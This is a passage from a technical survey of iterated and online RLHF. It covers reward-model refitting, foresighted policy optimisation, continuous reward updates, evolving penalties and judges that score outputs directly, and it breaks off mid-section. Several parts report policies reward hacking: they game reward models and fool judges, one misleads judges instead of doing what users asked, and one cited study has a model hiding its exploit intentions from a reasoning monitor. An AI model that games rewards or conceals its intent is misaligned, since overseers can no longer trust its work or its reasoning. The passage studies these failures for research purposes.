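Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the labels, which also largely prevented collapse in the small simulation. Their reward model was an entire pretrained language model, which they refitted. Although much smaller than the gold model, it could represent far more than a network with two layers of 32 units. Their most reliable policies also restarted each round, which undoes the policy's movement that Gauthier and colleagues say makes a correction come too late.

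Alignment collapse could explain why policies that continued from the previous round did much worse, but so could the loss of variety that Wolf and colleagues suggest. One test would be to train such a policy further with a reward model trained on a broad range of outputs. A quick recovery would suggest that the reward model was the problem, and no recovery would suggest that the policy was.

Together, these results suggest that iterated RLHF risks collapse when the reward model is too simple for the task, the training data includes little from earlier rounds, and the policy never returns to its earlier behavior. They do not show that it collapses in general.

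### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues' remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the reward. The exact term requires the inverse of H, a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for a large network. They replace H with the identity matrix and ḡ with the gradient of the answer's own score. For squared error, the corrected reward is

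r_φ − γ · ( r_φ − r* ) · ‖∇_φ r_φ‖²

where γ sets the strength of the correction. The squared length is never negative, so this version always penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones, unlike the exact term.

The approximation also changes what the method does. If γ · ‖∇_φ r_φ‖² equals 1, the corrected reward is exactly r*, the target reward. This version therefore relies less on foresight than on correcting the learned reward with the true one, and a team with access to the true reward during training could train the policy on it directly.

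In practice r* is unknown, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a "lookahead" version, which estimates the error from two successive reward models. If the latest update lowered an answer's score, the previous model had probably overrated it. For ratings, the correction is the new score minus the old one. For comparisons, they estimate how overconfident the reward model is by dividing the change in the score gap between two answers by the squared length of that gap's gradient.

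### The language-model test

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, over 500 steps. At each step the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, which was corrected in one version and uncorrected in the other. The reward model then trained on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. In place of a human judge, a frozen copy of the original Llama model chose the answer to which it assigned the higher average probability per token.

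They then compared the trained policies on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and used another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to judge the answers.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the judge's preferences vs. ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
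| FPO with the judge's preferences vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is large, but FPO had more information than ordinary training. At each step, it used the frozen model's preferences on all eight candidates, while ordinary training used only the label for the chosen answer. The experiment has no run that picks the candidate the frozen model ranks highest, so it doesn't show whether the steering formula adds anything to this extra information.

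The frozen model scores an answer by its probability under the model the policy started from, which is an unusual standard. The correction may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. The published comparisons do not include the starting model, so it is unclear whether any of the three training methods improved on it.

Some of the wins may reflect caution more than knowledge. The Qwen judge had instructions to penalize confident falsehoods, and in several published examples the policy trained with the frozen model's preferences declined to answer. In one of them, it failed to identify the United Arab Emirates from a simple description, which both other policies identified correctly.

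Lookahead FPO is the fairer test, because it gets no extra labels. Its estimate of the reward model's error had the right sign 93% of the time, and in 45% of steps the correction changed which answer the policy trained on. But Lookahead FPO's advantage was small, and nearly half the comparisons were ties. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The experiment also used only one training seed, so this is weak evidence that the method works without access to the true preferences.

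The theory also doesn't fully fit ordinary reward models, because it assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount and so has a single minimum. Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption failed at all 81 points they checked during the neural-network simulation. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one using H⁻¹, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would mean identical directions). In the language-model test, they trained only the reward model's final layer, which makes the comparison loss convex, though not necessarily strongly convex. Retraining the whole network would make the loss non-convex.

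### When repeated retraining settles down

The same loop exists outside RLHF. A traffic forecast changes which roads people take, and a credit score changes how borrowers behave. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict, and study whether a model repeatedly retrained on data it has influenced eventually settles. Gauthier and colleagues note the connection with iterated RLHF, where the reward model makes the predictions and the policy reacts to them.

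The condition for convergence uses three quantities:

- κ is the most that the data can move when φ changes by one unit.
- s is the most that the gradient of the loss can change when the data moves by one unit.
- m is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, which must be strongly convex.

The distance between two datasets here is the average distance that the data points would have to move to turn one into the other. Suppose φ changes by an amount d between two rounds. The data then moves by at most κ · d, which changes the gradient by at most s · κ · d, and the curvature limits the resulting change in the next fit to s · κ · d / m. Each change is therefore smaller than the previous one if

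κ · s / m < 1

When this holds, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, where the model is already the best fit to the data it produces. Convergence is not guaranteed when the ratio is 1 or more, although a particular system may still converge.

The KL weight β affects κ, because the same change in scores moves a policy further when the penalty is weaker. The length example illustrates this, though it is far simpler than a real run. Suppose the policy now trains to its optimum in every round, with a penalty of (β/2) · a² in place of the KL penalty. Gauthier and colleagues show that the KL penalty becomes quadratic for a very narrow normal distribution. The optimum is a = w/β. The team fits w by squared error to the average value of ten extra words, 6 − a, so s and m are both 1. Changing w by one point changes a, and hence the data, by 1/β. The condition becomes 1/β < 1, or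 β > 1.

With β = 2, summary length goes from 60 words to 45, then 52.5, and settles at 50. With β = 0.5, the balance point is 70 words, but a policy that starts at 72 moves to 66, then 78, 54 and 102, and each overshoot is twice the last. The threshold for settling, β = 1, depends on the units in this example and doesn't apply to the β values that developers use, but lowering β generally makes the process less stable. For a language model, the 2ε/β bound on changes in the optimal log-probabilities also grows as β shrinks.

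Real policies usually stop short of the optimum, which weakens their reaction. Smaller policy updates between refits have a similar effect, so it also matters how fast the policy is updated relative to the reward model. None of these experiments measures κ for a language model, and strong convexity fails for ordinary neural networks. The condition is therefore more useful for understanding what makes retraining unstable than for certifying that a particular run is stable.

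Retraining can converge to the wrong length. For β = 2, the best trade-off between the target reward and the penalty is at 45 words, but repeated retraining settles at 50. The reward model predicts the readers' ratings perfectly at 50 words, but the policy still overshoots because its gradient omits the steering term.

### Giving the reward model the lead

Several other researchers also write RLHF as a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem that contains another one, but they reverse the order. The reward model leads, and the policy follows by becoming optimal for it:

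minimise L( θ̂(φ), φ ) over φ, where θ̂(φ) maximises J(θ, φ)

The aim is a reward model that remains accurate on outputs from the policy it is used to train. This directly addresses distribution shift, because the loss uses the trained policy's outputs instead of the starting policy's. In practice, developers alternate between training the two models, so neither order simply describes what happens. Developers choose an order according to which model's effect on the other they want the training algorithm to take into account.

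PARL, an algorithm by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024), calculates how the optimal policy changes with the reward model and includes this in the reward model's gradient. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) point out in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* that this calculation requires second derivatives and a strongly convex problem for the policy. Reinforcement learning problems are not generally convex, so the optimal policy may not be unique, and the gradient through it may not exist.

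Shen and colleagues avoid that gradient by adding a penalty. They minimise

L(θ, φ) + M · [ max_θ′ J(θ′, φ) − J(θ, φ) ]

The bracket measures how far the current policy falls short of the best one for the current reward model. A larger weight M penalizes this shortfall more heavily, and they prove that M must grow in proportion to 1/δ to keep the shortfall within δ. Their algorithm first finds an approximately optimal policy for the current reward, then uses it to update θ and φ together. The number of outer updates needed for accuracy ε grows roughly as M/ε. Making both δ and ε ten times smaller therefore takes about 100 times as many updates, each of which involves its own reinforcement learning problem.

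Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, use a similar penalty but allow both models to be neural networks. They point out that many earlier analyses treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for each output, which makes the problem strongly convex but does not describe a language model. They bound the squared gap between the reward model's objective and its best possible value. Reducing that gap to ε takes a number of samples proportional to ε^(−7/2), up to logarithmic factors, so a tenfold reduction needs about 3,200 times as many samples. (The paper's list of contributions gives an exponent of −3/2, but its theorem and abstract give −7/2.)

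This rate leaves out some errors that more samples do not remove. Two depend on how well the networks can represent the policy's advantages and value function. Another shrinks only as the sixth root of the network's width, so reducing it tenfold takes a network a million times wider.

Gaur and colleagues get convergence to a global optimum from an assumption called weak gradient domination:

√μ · ( best value − current value ) ≤ length of the gradient

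Here μ is a positive constant. If the gradient is zero, the current value is already the best one, so the assumption rules out poor local optima. It is weaker than strong convexity, but the paper has no experiments to check whether it holds for a reward model and a language model trained together.

| Work | Leader | Main result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Policy | Splits the full gradient in two; proves a suboptimal outcome for a linear reward model | Strongly convex reward model loss for the gradient split |
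| PARL | Reward model | Gives a gradient that includes the policy's response | Strongly convex policy problem; second derivatives |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward model | Bounds the number of updates for a penalty method using only first derivatives | Finite sets of states and actions; smooth objectives; a nearly optimal policy for each update |
| Gaur and colleagues | Reward model | Bounds the samples needed to approach a global optimum with neural networks | Weak gradient domination; networks that can represent the required functions |

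The results with the reward model as leader concern its accuracy, not the quality of the policy. The reward model's loss also depends on how easy the answers are to compare. The label is predictable when one answer is obviously good and the other obviously bad, but two equally good answers give an average loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. Choosing a reward model only to minimise this loss therefore somewhat favours one that keeps the policy's answers uneven in quality.

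## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

A team can update the reward model and the policy together every few minutes, instead of waiting for a round to end before changing the reward model. The policy then has little time to exploit any one error, but the reward it trains on keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues used this approach for robots and games in 2017, and several groups applied versions of it to language models in 2026. Their methods differ mainly in where the reward model gets its new information.

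### One step of the loop

A typical step runs as follows:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. Some source provides a new training signal about those answers.
3. The reward model takes a gradient step on that signal.
4. The updated reward model scores every answer in the batch.
5. The policy takes a gradient step on those scores.

As after any refit, the same version of the reward model should score the whole batch in step 4.

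Continuous updating adjusts the existing reward model in small steps, whereas iterated RLHF usually fits a new one in each round. Each update takes little compute, but neither the reward model nor the policy ever returns to an earlier state. Continuous updating therefore gives up restarting the policy, which was the most reliable choice in the four-round experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

### Fresh preferences

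The most direct signal for updating the reward model is a new set of choices between the policy's latest answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) starts both the policy and the reward model from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. At each step, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the system collects one choice per prompt. The paper compares this method with offline RLHF, where all the choices are between the starting policy's answers, and with a periodic version that retrains both models after every 400 batches.

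Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues show this decline but don't explain it. Keeping an earlier checkpoint avoided it and a lower learning rate delayed it, but both led to worse results than their own remedy, which they call an affirmative nudge. When the policy trains on answer y from a pair (y, y′), the signal is

p_φ( y beats y′ | x ) − 1/2 + ε

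where p_φ is the reward model's predicted probability and ε is a small positive constant. Suppose the reward model gives y a 60% chance of winning. Without ε, the signals for y and y′ are +0.10 and −0.10. With ε = 0.03 they become +0.13 and −0.07, so the policy moves towards the better answer more strongly than it moves away from the worse one. If the chance is 51%, both signals are positive and both answers become more likely.

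A constant added to every signal would have no average effect if the answers were ordinary samples from the policy, for the same reason that a baseline has none. But the system samples only from the five most probable tokens at each position and trains partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so the constant favours text that the policy already tends to write. This plausibly helps because lowering a rejected answer's probability must raise the probability of something else, possibly incoherent text that nobody has sampled or scored, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

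The most efficient version also chooses which answers to compare. Its reward model has 100 additional small networks that estimate the score, and the system selects the pair on which their predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this version matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from combining continuous updating with better selection of pairs. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but that requires extending the offline curve to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as they used.

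A simulator, rather than people, made all of these choices, using a larger reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It also evaluated the final policies, so any bias it has would affect both training and evaluation. The simulator returns labels immediately. With human labellers, collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 would mean either pausing training more than 300 times to wait for labels or continuing to train the policy before they arrive.

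### Human critiques that the system can reuse

Human feedback collected before training can sometimes provide labels for new outputs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, train a policy to read two answers, write a critique and pick the better one. Because there are only two options, the policy can choose correctly for bad reasons. In the models they examined, roughly 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques.

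People wrote critiques for part of the training data. As the policy writes new critiques of the same answers, GPT-5-mini compares their main arguments with those in the human critiques. A second network, MetaRM, trains on these comparisons and scores the policy's critiques of answers that have no human critique. At every training step, MetaRM updates on the examples with human critiques before it scores the rest.

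A version of MetaRM frozen after its initial training started about as accurate as the continually updated version but became less accurate as the policy changed. The updated version stayed accurate and produced better policies. This is direct evidence that updating the reward model can counter distribution shift without changes to the policy's task or the original human feedback. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the full method lengthened each training step from 156 to 196 seconds when scoring ran alongside sampling.

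The approach needs a fixed reference to compare new outputs with, which an open-ended request for a story doesn't provide. A human critique of two particular answers can serve as one because it stays relevant however the policy phrases its own critique.

### Labels from the reward model's own scores

Some methods update the reward model without any outside judgement. They score the policy's answers with the reward model, label the higher-scoring ones as preferred, and train the reward model on the resulting pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss on such a pair falls as the gap between the two scores widens, so training on the pair widens the gap and never reverses the order. If the reward model scores a 120-word summary 0.8 points above a better 40-word one, the update reinforces the mistake. The mistake can be corrected only if training on other pairs changes how the model scores these two summaries.

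*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAVE, a method that tries to select the more reliable labels. SAVE adds an output to the reward model to predict the policy's average score on each prompt. It labels answers that score above this prediction as good and those that score below it as bad. Early in training, it discards answers that score close to the prediction. Throughout training, it skips prompts whose remaining answers are all good or all bad. It then updates the reward model to raise the scores of the good answers and lower those of the bad ones, rescores the group of answers and updates the policy.

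SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% with one policy and to 76.7% with another. Further training on an existing preference dataset gave 76.4%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers left accuracy almost unchanged. Using the group's mean instead of a learned prediction to separate "good" answers from "bad" ones reduced accuracy to about 69%. A likely reason is that this method labels some answers "good" and others "bad" in every group, even when all of them are equally good.

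Part of SAVE's gain does not depend on the policy changing, since accuracy still reached 76.5% and 76.4% with the policy frozen. Wang and colleagues argue that policy training supplies useful examples because it exposes the reward model's errors. Their proof assumes that the reward model's loss is sensitive to those errors. This assumption is doubtful when the reward model is confidently wrong and the labels come from its own scores.

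The best policies came from using SAVE to update the reward model continuously, then training a new policy with the improved reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, a 4-billion-parameter policy won 51.7% of comparisons after GRPO with the original reward model, 53.3% when trained alongside SAVE, and 54.2% when newly trained with the improved reward model.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) introduces R2M, whose reward model receives both the text and the policy's hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for each token. Only the final scoring layer and the part that combines the text with the hidden states continue to train. The preference pairs are again the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group. A second loss term makes the top answers stand out more, which would also exaggerate the lead of an overrated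 answer.

| Reward model, with RLOO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | Summarisation win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Further trained on labelled pairs | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 81.6 |

The AlpacaEval figures are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and the summarisation figures for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. Updating the scoring layer on its own labels helped with dialogue but lowered the summarisation score by more than eight points. Self-labelling may not be the only cause, since further training on labelled pairs was followed by a similar drop.

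The hidden states seem to carry useful information, since replacing them with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval figure to 25.4%, below the frozen reward model's. Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit to keeping the reward model aligned with the changing policy. However, their main ablations don't include hidden states from a frozen copy of the policy, so the gain might come from a second network's representation of the text, whether or not that network changes. When Wang and colleagues tested R2M in their SAVE experiments, it improved all three measures for one policy, but for the other it improved only the length-controlled win rate and lowered the other two.

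R2M's score depends on the policy's hidden states, so a policy update can change the score of the same text even if the reward model's parameters stay the same.

### Penalties for exploited behaviour

Another option is to leave the reward model alone and correct its scores. Dynalize, from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, uses a separate language model to look for behaviour that the reward model overrates. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers with their scores and can propose one penalty, such as "Stacked multi-part questions". A smaller model checks every later answer against the current list, and the training reward becomes

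r_φ(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties that the answer triggers)

The system removes a penalty when sampled answers no longer trigger it. It proposes penalties in the background, without delaying policy training.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling and on creative writing. They measured quality with MindEval, which scores simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench, which scores stories from 0 to 100. "End" is the average over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

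| Training reward | Counselling, peak | Counselling, end | Writing, peak | Writing, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while quality fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Some habits spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning that mentioned the Reddit forum where the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

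Stopping the uncontrolled runs at their peaks would have recovered about 60–70% of Dynalize's final advantage. The rest is an improvement over early stopping, at least by these benchmarks. No run used a list of penalties written in advance, so the experiments don't show how much the updating itself contributes.

For comparison, the team used the discovered behaviours to build about 15,000 new preference pairs for retraining the reward model. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalty and scored highly under the old reward model, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to about 30,000 original examples. The new reward model's test accuracy was almost the same as the old one's (78.6% against 78.5%), and a new policy exploited it too. MindEval scores rose and then fell, and Dynalize found mostly different penalties in this setting.

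This result favours correcting errors as they appear, but it is a weak test of retraining in general. The new pairs came from one earlier run, with no new human judgements. The team also retrained only once, whereas the gains Wolf and colleagues found built up over several rounds.

The problem persisted when the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient and the reward model received the earlier replies as context. Training on the reward model alone again raised the reward score, but the MindEval score eventually fell.

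### Rewards that move by definition

Some rewards change during training even when the reward model is frozen. A generative reward model reads two answers and writes a judgement of which is better. One way to turn these judgements into numerical rewards is to count how many of the policy's other samples an answer beats. An answer that beats six of seven other samples early in training may beat only three later, because the policy's samples have improved.

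Eight samples form 28 pairs, and each pair produces one win, so the total is always 28 and the average reward stays the same however good the policy becomes. The reward curve therefore can't show whether the policy is improving.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, compare this method with one that uses fixed anchors, answers written in advance by a reference policy. Each sample's reward is then proportional to the number of anchors it beats, so the standard never changes. They argue that rivals drawn from the current policy add a term to the gradient:

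∇J = E[ r · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] + E[ ∇r ]

The second term appears because changing θ also changes the rivals. Wang and colleagues describe this as a moving target that makes training less stable.

The moving target is less harmful than this suggests. If an answer and its rival both come from the same policy, each wins half the time on average, whatever the policy is. The full objective is therefore constant, and the two terms of its gradient, one for the answer and one for the rival, cancel exactly. Ordinary training keeps only the answer's term, which pushes the policy to beat its current version, and that can be a useful direction. Trouble is more likely when preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because the policy can then keep circling without improving.

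Fixed anchors rule out this kind of circling, but they can become too easy to beat. Once the policy beats every anchor, all its answers earn the same reward and the gradient disappears. Comparing against answers sampled from the current policy avoids this, since those answers improve as the policy does.

The measured differences between the two methods are small. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a policy that reasons before answering, counting wins against other samples scored 38.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and using anchors scored 39.4%. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, counting wins scored higher, at 36.4% against 35.8% for anchors. Both methods did better than using the reward model's stated probability of preferring an answer, which scored 35.8% with the larger model and 31.4% with the smaller. Most of the improvement therefore came from using rankings, and little came from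 fixing the standard. Anchors also required more judgements at these settings. Comparing eight samples with eight anchors takes 64 judgements, while comparing the samples with one another takes at most 28.

### How fast the reward model has to adapt

When both models change, their relative speed matters. Two-timescale stochastic approximation is the standard mathematical treatment of two coupled quantities that learn from noisy samples at different rates. For RLHF, the updates are

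θ_(t+1) = θ_t + a_t · (estimated policy gradient, using φ_t)

φ_(t+1) = φ_t − b_t · (estimated gradient of the reward model's loss, using outputs from π_θ_t)

where a_t and b_t are the step sizes. Both shrink over time, but the policy's shrinks faster, so that a_t / b_t approaches zero. With a_t = t^(−0.9) and b_t = t^(−0.6), for example, the policy's step is about one eighth of the reward model's after 1,000 updates. From the reward model's point of view, the policy is then almost standing still, and there is time to get close to φ̂(θ_t), the best fit to the current policy's outputs. The policy in turn trains on a reward model that is already nearly fitted.

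Language-model training normally doesn't make the ratio vanish, so some lag remains. Suppose each policy update moves the best fit by a distance δ in the same direction, and each reward model update closes a fraction ρ of the gap. The gap settles at

δ · (1 − ρ) / ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the reward model stays one policy update behind. If ρ is 0.1, it stays nine behind.

The earlier length example shows what lag can do. There, a is the number of extra words in tens, w is the reward model's score for each ten, and refitting sets w to 6 − a. Now let the two change together in small steps:

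change in a = η · w

change in w = ρ · ( 6 − a − w )

If ρ is at least four times η, summaries lengthen smoothly towards 90 words. If the rates are equal, they reach 108 words before shortening again, and if ρ is only a quarter of η, they reach 165. The threshold of four is specific to this example, but in general a slow reward model keeps rewarding further change in the same direction after it has stopped helping.

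Even without lag, the summaries end up at 90 words instead of 60, because updating the reward model faster doesn't add the missing steering term.

Updating the reward model with a larger step on each batch reduces the lag but makes the model fit more of the noise in the batch. For example, if people prefer one kind of answer 70% of the time, an estimate of that share from a batch of 64 choices has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

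None of the 2026 studies above varies the ratio of step sizes, so there is no measured best value for RLHF. They test only the extremes, where either the reward model or the policy is frozen. The frozen MetaRM sets the reward model's speed to zero, and SAVE gained less with a frozen policy than with a moving one. A lower learning rate delayed collapse for Asghari and colleagues, which is compatible with the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio.

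Updating a reward model while the policy trains resembles training a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Heusel and colleagues (2017) gave the two networks separate learning rates and reported better images than with a single rate. The comparison is limited because the second network is always trained with correct labels for which images are real, while a reward model depends on scarce labels that may be wrong.

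### Whether adaptation only hides reward hacking

A serious objection to all of these methods is that training against an evaluator that keeps adapting may remove only the exploits the evaluator can detect. The policy and the evaluator could then settle into a state where the scores look good but the remaining exploits are harder to see.

Under Dynalize, an exploit that the judge detects with probability q incurs an average penalty of 0.5q points. If the exploit raises the reward model's score by 0.2 points, it still yields a net gain whenever q is below 40%. Training would therefore reduce an obvious version of the behaviour and favour a subtler one. Baker and colleagues (2025) saw something similar when they trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. With enough optimisation, the model kept exploiting its coding tasks, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention to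 do so.

A different version of the objection applies to self-labelling. If the reward model learns from its own scores, it and the policy can increasingly agree while both move away from what people want. This is harder to rule out in R2M, because the reward model takes as input the internal states of the policy it scores.

One reply is that a frozen reward model is no safer, because it leaves the obvious exploits in place and has no defence against subtle ones. For matters of style, a less visible exploit may also be less harmful. For example, it is not a problem if a model occasionally starts a response with "Okay". This argument works poorly for false claims or flattery, which are harmful partly because they are hard to notice.

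Evidence from outside the training loop is a better test of whether a gain reflects more than one policy and one evaluator adapting to each other. SAVE's improved reward model also helped a fresh policy, which is hard to explain if the gain came only from such adaptation. Independent judges can provide similar evidence, but the studies differ in how independent their judges were.

| Study | Source of the new signal | Judge of the trained policy |
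|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same simulator |
| Wang and colleagues (MetaRM) | Human critiques, compared by GPT-5-mini | Benchmarks with preference labels |
| Wang and colleagues (SAVE) | The reward model's own scores | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Huang and colleagues (R2M) | The reward model's own scores and the policy's hidden states | GPT-4 on MT-Bench, among others |
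| Baldo and colleagues (Dynalize) | Penalties written by GLM 5.2 | GLM 5.2; two other models for counselling |
| Wang and colleagues (RRC) | Comparisons by a generative reward model | GPT-5 on the chat benchmarks |

Dynalize's overlap is the most worrying, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the results. Baldo and colleagues therefore had Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rate the same counselling conversations. Dynalize's lead at the end of training was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2, so bias in GLM 5.2's ratings does not explain the lead. The creative-writing results were not checked with other judges.

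The final judges in all these studies were language models, except in MetaRM, whose task is to predict preferences. These judges can detect exploits specific to one reward model, but they may share its bias toward confident or agreeable answers. The objection is therefore unresolved for errors that language models share. In a stronger test, people would compare the adapted policy with an early checkpoint from ordinary training, looking in particular for faults that the evaluator never flagged.

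## Old preference labels and preferences that change

A reward model that is updated as the policy changes can still learn from outdated feedback. "Stale feedback" can mean any of three things, each of which needs a different remedy: a correct judgement of outputs that the policy no longer produces, a judgement that people would now reverse, or a stored score from an earlier version of the reward model.

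Suppose readers of the forum summaries preferred 50-word summaries to 30-word ones last year and still do, but the policy now writes 100 to 120 words. The old labels are still correct, so giving them less weight would discard good information. The reward model also needs comparisons between summaries of 100 to 120 words.

Now suppose the readers have switched to phones. They chose 50 words over 20 in 80% of 1,000 old comparisons, but chose 20 words in 80% of 200 new ones. The pooled choices still favour 50 words by 840 to 360, so collecting new labels has not been enough to change the overall result. If each old label counts a tenth as much as a new one, the weighted totals favour 20 words by 180 to 120.

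Stored scores are the easiest to fix because the stored text can be rescored without new human judgements. In the earlier example, a refit lowered a 50-word summary's score from 1.2 to 0.9. If the refitted model gives a new 40-word summary a score of 1.0, the stored 1.2 makes the older summary look better, even though the refitted model scores it lower. Replacing the 1.2 with 0.9 corrects the comparison.

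### Asking a language model for every score

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human labellers with a language model. In the usual version, the language model compares pairs of outputs and a reward model learns from its choices. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that this reward model becomes "stale" as the policy moves away from the outputs in those pairs, and that retraining it periodically takes a lot of time.

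Their alternative, direct-RLAIF, has no separate reward model. During training, an off-the-shelf language model rates each output from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. If it gives 60% to a rating of 7 and 40% to a rating of 8, the score is 7.4. The algorithm then rescales the score to between −1 and 1.

On summarisation, human evaluators preferred the direct version's outputs to those of the starting policy 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained on a reward model. The direct version won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with that policy. Both methods used the same small labeller, a version of Google's PaLM 2. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring did better because it avoids both staleness and the errors that a reward model makes when it learns to imitate the labeller. The experiment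 does not show how much each contributed. Retraining the reward model on the latest outputs would have helped, because any remaining gap could not have come from staleness.

Direct scoring removes the need to collect new labels whenever the policy changes, but the judge is still a fixed model with its own errors. The small PaLM 2 labeller agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest version. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

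judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

The policy can exploit the judge's bias, as it can with any frozen reward model, even if the judge scores every output immediately. For example, the policy can write long answers or praise its own answers.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this on school maths problems. Frozen judges marked solutions correct or incorrect without seeing the reference answers, and small Qwen2.5 policies were trained on those verdicts using GRPO with no KL penalty. The table shows results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of held-out problems before this training.

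| Judge | Answers accepted at the start (%) | Answers accepted at step 150 (%) | Problems solved at step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68 | 100 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57 | 91 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47 | 58 | 33 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62 | 100 | 2 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59 | 94 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60 | 88 | 30 |

Every judge accepted more answers as training went on, but the policy solved no more problems. Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool. The family mattered too, since the two 7-billion-parameter judges gave very different results. Even the strongest judge accepted a fluent solution that wrongly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

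As a control, Wang trained policies with the correct answers as the reward. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy ended at 32%, so the judges explain why it got worse but not why it failed to improve. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points when trained with correct answers, but had gained nothing by step 150 when trained with the best judge. The judges made these errors from the first step, before the policy had changed, so staleness did not cause them and fresher feedback from the same judge would not remove them.

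A judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit, but the remaining exploits can be worse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges of up to 14 billion parameters on labels from a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Every policy trained with judges that scored immediately eventually earned high training rewards while its gold score fell, and a larger judge only delayed this. The gold score kept rising when the judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning.

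Reading the outputs showed that an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what users asked. The same outputs misled GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. The trick still worked after Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target it. The policy had never trained on rewards from the gold judge, so using a stronger off-the-shelf model does not by itself make direct scoring safe.

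Direct scoring also takes a lot of compute, because the judge must process every rollout. Running the reasoning judges took as many machines as training the policy. Training was about six times slower when the judges compared outputs in pairs instead of scoring each one.

### Discounting old labels

An AI judge does not solve the problem of preferences that change, because its own idea of a good answer stays fixed until someone changes the model or its instructions. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, study datasets collected over a period in which people's preferences shift, for example because of new information or cultural trends. Ordinary training treats the resulting contradictions as noise. Their time-varying Bradley-Terry model lets the reward depend on the period t in which someone made the judgement:

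P(y_w beats y_l | x, t) = σ( r(x, y_w, t) − r(x, y_l, t) )

They make no assumption about when preferences change, only about how much. Let θ*_t be the parameters of the best policy for the preferences of period t, and let T be the present. The variation budget B_T is a limit on the total movement:

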